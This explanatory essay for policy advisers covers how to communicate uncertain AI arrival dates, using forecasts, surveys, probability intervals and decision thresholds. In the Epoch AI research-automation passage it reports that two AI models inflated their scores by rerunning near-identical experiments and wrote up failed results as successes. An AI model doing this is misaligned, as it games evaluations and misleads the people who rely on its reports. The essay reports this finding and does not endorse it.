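# How to communicate deep uncertainty about AI arrival times to decision makers

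## Why the arrival date of advanced AI is deeply uncertain

An AI timeline is a person's or group's view of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or effect. The most important level for public planning is transformative AI, which means AI whose effects change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and well-informed people disagree by decades. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave even odds that AI would fully automate remote work by 2045. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay that sets these two views side by side, warns that forecasters often mean different events by similar words. Different definitions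 don't explain all of the disagreement, however, because three forecasters who answered an identical question in 2023 still gave central dates that were far apart.

Ministers and boards need an answer about when advanced AI will arrive, even though the date is uncertain, because laws, budgets and new institutions take years to prepare. The kind of uncertainty determines what advisers can reasonably tell them.

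### How forecasters put a date into numbers

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution, which spreads 100% across every possible date and "never", rather than naming one year. For example, a hypothetical forecaster, Ames, writing in December 2026, gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 40% for 2028 to 2030, 30% for 2031 to 2040 and 10% for 2041 to 2050. The last 10% covers all later dates and "never".

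Adding these chances up from the earliest date gives the cumulative probability, the probability that the event has happened by a given date. For Ames it is 10% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030, 80% by 2040 and 90% by 2050. The median is the date when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, so Ames's median is 2030. The 80% interval runs from the date when it reaches 10% to the date when it reaches 90%, here 2027 to 2050. Ames thinks 2030 is as likely as not to end without transformative AI, so the median isn't a prediction, though people tend to hear it as one.

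Two equally invented colleagues, Burke and Cole, have read the same papers as Ames and come to other numbers.

| Probability of transformative AI by the end of | Ames | Burke | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 2028 | 24% | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 2032 | 60% | 27% | 10% |
| 2035 | 70% | 36% | 16% |
| 2040 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 2050 | 90% | 65% | 40% |
| 2060 | 93% | 74% | 50% |
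| 2100 | 97% | 90% | 75% |
| Median | 2030 | 2040 | 2060 |
| 80% interval | 2027 to 2050 | 2028 to 2100 | 2032 to after 2100 |

Cole leaves a 25% chance that transformative AI comes after 2100 or never, so Cole's interval has no upper end this century.

### Chance, ignorance and ambiguity

A player about to roll a fair die faces chance, because the player doesn't know which face will come up but knows that each has a one in six probability. If the die is in a closed box and the player has no idea what is on its faces, the player faces ignorance and can't even list the outcomes, let alone give odds on them. If three people who have handled similar dice then each offer different odds, all with decent reasons, the player knows a good deal more but faces ambiguity. Ambiguity is the part of uncertainty that no single probability distribution captures, and it shows as disagreement among reasonable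 distributions.

Each column in the table is a single probability distribution, and the ambiguity lies in the differences between columns. For the end of 2030, the probabilities range from 6% to 50%. There is also some ignorance, because transformative AI may arrive by a route that none of the three forecasts accounts for.

For a century, economists have distinguished uncertainty that people can measure from uncertainty they cannot. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces the distinction to Frank Knight, who called the first kind "risk" and the second "uncertainty". A business can invest with confidence against Knight's risks because it knows the probability distribution. Daniel Ellsberg later introduced ambiguity as a matter of degree that depends on the "amount, type, reliability, and unanimity of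 information". It is high when information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting.

Ellsberg's 1961 illustration is an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. When the same people choose between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", many take "black or yellow", because they know it covers 60 balls. The first choice implies that black has a probability below one in three and the second implies that it is above one in three, so no single probability distribution fits both. Ellsberg thought this pattern was a reasonable response to limited information, though some decision theorists call it a mistake. If Ellsberg is right, a minister who treats a guessed 25% differently from a well-measured 25% is not being irrational.

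The term "deep uncertainty" comes from policy analysis. Robert Lempert and colleagues use it for situations in which analysts do not know, or decision makers cannot agree on, the right model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible outcomes. Kopp and colleagues point out that this definition works more like a yes-or-no test than Ellsberg's sliding scale of ambiguity does. The two concepts still overlap heavily, because disagreement over models and probabilities produces ambiguity.

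Many theorists object that a rational person can always average several opinions into one distribution, and Forethought suggests that mixing the views of three real forecasters is a reasonable approach. But the result depends on the weights. Equal weights on Ames, Burke and Cole give a 25% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030. Giving Ames three-fifths of the weight and splitting the rest equally raises the chance to 35%, while giving Cole three-fifths lowers it to 18%. Kopp and colleagues call a situation ambiguous when analysts lack confidence in the weights or cannot agree on how to set them. Whether AI arrival dates are ambiguous in this sense therefore depends on whether anything in the evidence could settle the weights.

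### No agreed comparison and no agreed model

Forecasters could estimate the arrival date of advanced AI from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate, but there are too many candidates. An analyst who compares AI to electricity will expect decades between invention and upheaval, while one who compares it to the Apollo programme will expect years.

Even a purely mechanical rule requires a choice about which past attempts to count. Under a formula due to Laplace, after *n* years without success, the probability of at least one success in the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). If we count from 1956, when AI research got its name, seventy years of failure give a 14/85 chance of success by 2040, or about 16%. If we count from 2012, when neural networks came to dominate image recognition and the current approach took off, fourteen years of failure give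 14/29, or about 48%. The estimates differ only because of a judgement about which past attempts resemble the present one, which no data set can supply.

The other route is to model progress directly and extend the trend. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete. METR originally estimated that this horizon doubles every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later update, puts the doubling time for models released in 2025 at about three and a half months. A hundredfold increase, which is between six and seven doublings, would take nearly four years at the older rate and just under two at the newer one. To get a date for transformative AI from either rate, forecasters would also need to know how long a horizon would be enough, and nobody has measured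 that.

Progress has not clearly sped up on every measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four measures and found a speed-up on three of them, around the time that developers introduced "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. On the fourth, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their recent training on that kind of setting, which may be why it shows no speed-up. This explanation is sensible, but forecasters must still judge which conditions are closer to those that matter for transforming an economy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that the skills most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure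 as they grow.

### The same evidence, read in opposite ways

Kopp and colleagues say that ambiguity arises when reasonable analysts can interpret the same facts in very different ways. In the autumn of 2026, for example, analysts disagreed about whether AI had begun to speed up AI research. If it has, each generation of models could help build the next one faster, and Ames's column looks sensible. Otherwise, Burke and Cole have the stronger argument.

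OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured the work done inside the company by coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October the agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Extrapolating from these figures is risky because the mix of tasks also changed, so the rise could come from stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. Success also varied widely with the type of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished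 models.

Epoch AI had published a gloomier result in October. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two leading models each received 3,000 hours of processor time and one instruction, to invent a new way to improve a model after its main training. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models had rerun near-identical experiments, which let random variation inflate their scores, and both wrote up their results as if they had succeeded. Newer models that had probably memorised the human paper still did not match its result. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating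 AI R&D", but immediately add that progress has been exceptionally fast.

These two findings are compatible. OpenAI counted successes at bounded tasks that its staff chose to hand over, while Epoch AI tested a whole project from first idea to final result. Forecasters disagree about how much success at bounded tasks tells us about success at whole projects. Those who see research as a long chain of bounded tasks will expect the second to follow the first within a year or two, but those who think research is limited by judgement about what to try will not. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay built on two case studies, leans towards the latter view and objects that the usual benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

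Later in November OpenAI released a different sort of evidence, the "log-perplexity" of 13 of its models. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, reflects how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

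Whether the new pace will last is another matter, and here the readings scatter:

- Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, takes the data as further reason to believe that progress is accelerating and will probably go on doing so. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.
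- A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, sees a backlog clearing. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research paid off at once.
- Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss takes no account of the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. By Mowshowitz's reading of the same graph, OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which its models improved greatly by other means.

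Loss broke its trend when two broader capability indices did not. METR tentatively suggests this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's note.

Evidence from Anthropic is also disputed. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up, as The Rundown AI reports. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), the pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a twofold speed-up in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it, and that the likely cause was a new training method. Anthropic may have got the same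 one-off benefit a year later. The two explanations fit the past about equally well but lead to different forecasts, because a one-off gain does not compound.

Outsiders' lack of information explains only part of the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential material, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. Even with this access, researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what the material showed overall, and much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

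### How far the forecasts have moved

Forecasters have been responding to the evidence. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average forecast for artificial general intelligence (AI at roughly human level) fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years, according to Forethought. The passage of time alone would have reduced it only to about 45. Taking 2020 as the start, the expected date moved from around 2070 to around 2030.

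Specialists have also changed their forecasts. In surveys in 2022 and 2023, thousands of AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the estimated wait was about 30% shorter in the second survey. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a "short" timeline meant human-level AI in ten to twenty years. Many people known for long timelines now expect it within that span.

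It would be a mistake to extrapolate this slide, because a forecaster who expects to move to an earlier date next year has reason to move now. Forecasters have also moved in different directions. Since 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, known for early dates, has shifted later, while Erdil has shifted earlier. All these figures predate the evidence of autumn 2026, so anyone who quotes Metaculus in a briefing should take the number from the site that day and print the date beside it. The number could change substantially again. A ministry that had planned around the 2020 average would have been forty years off the 2025 average.

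### Three ways to state it

A briefer who has the Ames, Burke and Cole forecasts, and no agreed way to choose between them, has three options. The first is to state a wide range of dates. Averaging the three forecasts with equal weights gives an 80% interval from 2028 to some time after 2100. The second is to give no probability and instead describe a few possible futures against which to test a plan, such as arrival in 2029, arrival in 2045 and no arrival this century. The third is to put bounds on the probability, and say that the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 is between 6% and 50%.

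## Choosing the decision and the event before stating a date

Whichever of these forms a briefer chooses, the numbers describe one event, which may not be the one that matters to the reader. Ames, Burke and Cole forecast transformative AI. A labour minister may care more about when employers will start to replace office staff in large numbers, and a health minister about when an amateur could use AI to make a dangerous virus. These events could be many years apart. Before quoting any date, the briefer needs to know what the reader has to decide, how long the response would take, and which event it must come before.

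### Working back from the decision

Suppose a minister is deciding whether to create an inspectorate that tests AI models before companies release them. If passing the law takes a year and hiring takes another, an inspectorate approved in December 2026 opens at the end of 2028. That is too late if a company has already released a model capable of serious and irreversible harm. A single such release is enough, even if the model is expensive to run and few businesses use it.

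A colleague is considering wage insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI. The scheme might take the same two years to set up, but it would be too late only if many employers had already replaced staff by then. That requires AI to be cheap and reliable, and firms to reorganise their work around it. The same forecaster could reasonably give these two ministers dates ten years apart.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord chose transformative AI as his event because most plans should have their effect before it arrives, and it would disrupt any that matured later. One of his own decisions was whether to write another book. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have real influence. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He had previously assumed that there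 was no time left to write one. A project that needs twelve years would lose about half its value, since his median arrival date is 2038.

### How far the wording moves the date

AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group that ran the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, has asked similar questions since 2016, and its results show that small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted about 18,500 people in October 2023 who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 (15%) replied. Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. The team fitted a curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves.

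Two randomly chosen groups of researchers forecast the arrival of human-level AI, each working from a different description of it. One group of 1,714 forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other group of 774 forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. The averaged forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

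AI Impacts had found the same gap in a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, who put full automation of labour 122 years away, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a similar effect in a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences. Their median forecast was 25 years until AI could automate 90% of paid human tasks and 50 years until it could automate 99%.

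| Survey | Event | Even odds by about |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2016 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2138 |
| 2018 | AI can automate 90% of paid human tasks | 2043 |
| 2018 | AI can automate 99% of paid human tasks | 2068 |
| 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

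The gap between tasks and occupations is strange. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job likely to be among the last automated, which may have made them think of obstacles to automation. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have imagined employers adopting the machines, although both groups were told to consider only feasibility.

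That last possibility matters a great deal for the two ministers, because feasibility is close to what the inspectorate needs to know about, while wage insurance depends on adoption.

The form of the question changed the answers even when the event was the same. Half of the researchers were given a probability and asked for the year by which the event would be that likely. The other half were given a year and asked how likely the event was by then. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the raw answers to the "every task" question. The median researcher in the first group reached 50% at 20 years. In the second group, the median probability was only 30% at 20 years and took 40 years to reach 50%. The published 2047 date combines answers to both forms, and nobody knows which form gives better forecasts.

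Adamczewski also found that people had reported the task result far more widely than the occupation result, so the public has mostly heard the earlier date. He recommends merging the two results, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also recommends showing how far individuals disagree, which is clearly an improvement. The middle half of the researchers' estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Merging makes sense if tasks and occupations are two descriptions of the same event, but it would be a poor choice for a minister whose decision depends on one of them.

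The sample is less of a concern than the response rate suggests. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and tended to expect human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

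### Newer surveys and what they measure

The 2023 dates are now old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, had underestimated it by more. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

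The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent dates from a panel called LEAP, which answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the panel as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050.

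This date comes with two conditions that are easy to leave out of a briefing. The first is that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying this by the even odds for 2050 gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the same calculation gives about 60% by 2065, so the date with even odds overall lies between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, because medians from a group don't multiply exactly.) *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AGI forecasts, quotes 2050 in its summary without the 80%.

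The other condition is that more than half of the panel must agree that AGI exists. Panellists were forecasting when that would happen, and experts can be slow to agree. A footnote in the institute's post instead describes the event as the year when a commercial system beats "top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

A comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records that the institute had already reworded one headline forecast of its panel's opinion after criticism. The earlier wording presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match. That share would equal the probability only if the panel were sure to be unanimous. For example, an expert who is certain that the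 panel will split 23 to 77 sees no chance that most of it will choose "rapid".

### Too weak, already past or too vague

A precisely defined event can still be the wrong one to forecast. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, discusses a Metaculus question about whether "human-machine intelligence parity" will arrive before 2040. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters together put the probability at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if parity meant AGI in the ordinary sense, they would support making a safe transition to it a global priority. But the question's small print equates parity with performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They accept the 96% on that definition but consider it nearly useless for policy, because exam results do not even show whether AI will replace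 workers.

Metaculus chose exams because anyone can check the result. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject probabilities of human extinction from AI as a basis for policy, see more promise in forecasts of economic and social effects such as upheaval in the labour market, though they admit that these are harder to define and measure. A briefer usually has to give up some precision to forecast an event that bears on the decision, and should do so. A minister considering wage insurance can work with a slightly imprecise forecast of job losses, but even a perfectly precise forecast of exam scores would not help.

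Under other definitions, AGI has already arrived. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, four academics at the University of California San Diego argue that current language models qualify. According to Johnson's article for the university, they define general intelligence as competence across many domains, with real depth in each. They do not require perfection, mastery of everything, a body or a humanlike way of thinking, since we don't demand all of these from people we regard as intelligent. They set out three levels of evidence and say that models have passed the first two, ordinary conversation and expert problem solving. Few humans reach the third, revolutionary scientific discovery.

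This is a reasonable account of intelligence, but it leaves out nearly everything a planner would ask about. The four academics deliberately exclude speed, efficiency and profitability, which they think industry has wrongly built into the term, but these qualities determine whether an employer replaces staff. They also treat autonomy as separate from intelligence, although they think autonomy makes shared governance urgent. A minister could accept the whole argument and still not know whether to fund wage insurance this year.

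So by late 2026 a minister who asked when AGI would arrive could have heard that it was already here, or that it was due around 2050. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, gave a third answer, "AGI 2027". Lee points out that this forecast doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to score it. Benaich is otherwise unusually strict about scoring. He marked only two of his ten predictions from the previous year as fully correct, and when a prediction had several conditions, he required all of them to be met. Lee also describes how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids the problem by predicting when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that can take over the programming at an AI company.

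Ord nevertheless thinks words like "AGI" are useful. In the Forethought essay, he imagines hikers who see a mountain rising through a cloud. As they climb, the mist thickens so gradually that they can't agree on when they entered the cloud. But the word "cloud" was useful at the foot of the mountain, when they decided to take ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view from above. Ord thinks "AGI" similarly helps people plan from a distance but becomes less useful near the boundary. He would set the bar for AGI somewhat higher than the *Nature* article does, but he agrees that it is already debatable whether we have reached it.

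His reply works as a defence of long-range planning, but it also implies that the word is becoming less useful, at least for decisions due in the next year or two. The hikers could avoid their argument by agreeing to rope up when they can see less than ten metres ahead. Similarly, a briefer can replace "AGI" with the event that would trigger the response, such as a model passing a stated test of dangerous capability, or a stated fall in the number of clerical jobs. Broad terms like "transformative AI" remain useful for longer-term decisions, provided each forecast includes a definition.

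### When the forecasters' disagreement matters

Once the decision and the event are clear, the briefer can work out how high the probability has to be before acting makes sense. Let *C* be the cost of preparing, which the ministry pays whatever happens. Let *p* be the probability that the event comes in time for the preparation to help, and *L* the loss that preparing would then avert. On average, preparing averts a loss of *p* × *L*, so it is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C* / *L*.

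Suppose Ames gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, Burke 20% and Cole 6%. If preparing costs 5 and averts a loss of 100 in the same units, the threshold for preparing is 5%. All three forecasts are above it, so the minister doesn't need to find out which is right. If preparing costs 20, the threshold rises to 20%. Ames would still prepare, Cole would not, and Burke would expect to do equally well either way. The disagreement now affects the decision, so it is worth spending time on the evidence behind it.

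The same rule can be used to infer a probability from a decision. A minister who declines to spend 20 to avert a loss of 100 is acting as though the probability of that loss were no higher than 20%, even if nobody has mentioned a number. AI Impacts makes a similar point in defending its survey, arguing that policy decisions are already bets on guesses about the future.

The rule's result depends heavily on the estimate of *L*. If the loss averted is 400 instead of 100, a cost of 20 gives a threshold of 5% and Cole joins the others. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. They warn that a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify halting AI development, even though no method supports the 1% figure. Part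 of the answer is to count only the loss that the measure would avert. For an inspectorate that would make a catastrophe slightly less severe, *L* should be that slight reduction, not the whole catastrophe. This keeps the thresholds for most measures well above zero, but it doesn't help when experts have no good estimate of what a measure would achieve. The rule also ignores ambiguity, and it gives a yes or no on one measure when ministries usually choose among several.

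The calculation above assumed that preparation works at once, but lead time also changes the result. If the inspectorate opens at the end of 2028, it can't help with anything that happens before then, so *p* should cover only the years when it is open and still useful. That makes *p* the cumulative probability at the date when the inspectorate stops being useful, minus the cumulative probability at its opening date.

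| Years in which the measure would help | Ames | Burke | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now to the end of 2030 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 2029 to 2030 | 26% | 10% | 4% |
| 2029 to 2035 | 46% | 26% | 14% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| 2033 to 2050 | 30% | 38% | 30% |

With a two-year delay and a useful life that ends in 2030, Cole's probability falls to 4%. That is below the cheap measure's 5% threshold, so even that measure no longer has unanimous support. The same row gives the risk of postponing the decision. If the minister waits until December 2028 to approve the inspectorate, it opens at the end of 2030 instead of the end of 2028, and the delay does harm only if the event comes in 2029 or 2030.

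For measures that take longer to prepare and stay useful for longer, the forecasters' probabilities that transformative AI will arrive during the useful period are closer together, and their order can change. Suppose a programme to train a new generation of AI inspectors would be ready at the end of 2032 and useful until 2050. Ames thinks there is a 60% chance that transformative AI will come before the programme is ready, and Cole thinks there is a 60% chance that it will come after 2050 or never. Both give a 30% chance that it will come in the years between, and Burke, whose median is 2040, gives a higher chance than either. At a threshold of 20%, all three would approve the programme, although their medians are thirty years apart.

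## Stating a wide range or a full distribution of dates

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks people should judge any AI timeline by how it spreads probability over the years rather than by its median. In a Forethought essay from March 2026, he argues that most people should have "broad timelines", meaning a probability distribution that spans several decades, rather than short or long ones.

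### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord begins by noting that informed people still disagree, even though they keep revising their forecasts in response to evidence. A forecaster who defends a narrow range of years has to believe that equally informed people whose forecasts fall outside it are almost certainly wrong. But when two equally informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time. The forecasters also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

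This argument assumes that the forecasters are equally credible. An adviser with good reason to trust Burke more than Ames can give Burke's forecast more weight, but will rarely have reason to ignore Ames altogether, so the adviser's range should still be wide.

Many forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, is a leading advocate of early dates. When Ord wrote the essay, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He sets a high bar for transformative AI, which must also be capable of taking over the world if it had the wrong goals.

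Older forecasts were similarly wide. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. They disagreed, but their curves had the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped a good deal. Epoch AI collected leading estimates the same year, and every one had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide.

Ord's last step is to show what a single year leaves out. Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028 and then fell slowly. That peak, or mode, is the most likely single year, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. Quoting his median as "four years" would hide the 10% chance he gave to the first year and the 10% he gave to dates more than 25 years away. Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "four years" as "between 3 and 5 years".

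He also suspects that people who argue about timelines are often describing different parts of similar distributions. Burke, for example, gives a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance of arrival after 2040 or never. A campaigner could accurately quote Burke to support the claim that AI might transform the world within four years, and a sceptic could do the same for the claim that it will probably take more than ten.

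### What forecasters expected in 2026

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives separate forecasts for when the automated coder will arrive. That milestone is reached when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | Event | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
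| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | about 2126 |
| Kokotajlo, as of March 2026 | AI that matches top experts | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

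The last three forecasters are colleagues who share a computer model and most of their evidence, but their 90% dates are up to forty years apart. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's site, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference between him and Kokotajlo was intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is leading to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that the two were not converging, Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". This supports Ord's view that sharing evidence will not by itself end the disagreement.

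A simple version of the group's model helps explain why the distributions are so wide. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simple model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses are an uplift of 2 today (engineers work twice as fast), a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

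But nobody is sure of today's uplift. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave an average of 4, which may be too high. With the other two guesses unchanged, starting from 1.2 moves the arrival to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would double the wait.

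Forecasters should also allow for the chance that their model is wrong. Halstead's version of the full model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

Ord claims that even the best-known forecaster of early dates gives a broad range, but Kokotajlo's interval for the automated coder is only a little over three years wide. This is partly because an automated coder is a narrower and nearer event than transformative AI. The August forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down. Allowing for a pause or a restrictive law would stretch the interval towards later dates. A minister who only wants to know what to expect needs this wider interval, but one considering such a law should want the forecast without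 the allowance, because it shows what would happen if the government did nothing.

In late November, the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts were still those from August. By then, according to a reader's comment on its site, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts had moved from 2030 to November 2028. Another reader there reported that Metaculus's median date for AGI was February 2033 on 4 September. In July, Ord was still giving 2038 for transformative AI.

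In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave later dates than Ord. If AGI arrives this century, the panel's median expert gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. On the same condition, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts also give a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, which lowers their probability of AGI by 2039 to about 20%. Ord gives a 50% chance by 2038 to an event that is, if anything, harder to reach, so different definitions can't explain the gap.

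### Combining forecasts

A briefer with several forecasts of the same event can average the probabilities for each date. An equally weighted average of the Ames, Burke and Cole forecasts gives a 12% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2028, 25% by 2030, 41% by 2035, 52% by 2040 and 65% by 2050. The combined median is about 2039.

The combined median is usually a better summary than the average of the three medians, which is 2043. Suppose Cole became much more sceptical about arrival later this century, so that Cole's median moved from 2060 to 2160 but Cole's probabilities up to 2050 stayed the same. The average of the medians would rise by 33 years, to about 2077. The combined median would stay at 2039, because nobody's probabilities for the years before 2040 had changed. And if Cole decided that transformative AI would probably never arrive, Cole would have no median to average.

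Averaging dates also hides some of the risk in the early years, which matter most to a minister deciding how quickly to open an inspectorate. Ames's forecast reaches 10% in 2027, Burke's in 2028 and Cole's in 2032. The average of those dates is 2029, but the average of the three probabilities reaches 10% during 2028. The results differ because averaging probabilities gives Ames's early probabilities a third of the weight, while averaging dates lets Cole's late date offset part of Ames's early one.

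If a briefer averaged forecasts of different events, such as Kokotajlo's automated coder and Ord's transformative AI, the resulting date would not be a forecast of any particular event.

Track records could help to set the weights. In Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, people did pretty well if they assumed that what AI company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may have underestimated the pace of progress. Its median expert predicted in the spring that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, but METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. These results are a reason to give more weight to forecasters who expect earlier dates when forecasting the next few years. They are much weaker evidence on whether 2040 or 2060 is the better median, since a forecaster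 can be right about the speed of progress and wrong about how far there is to go.

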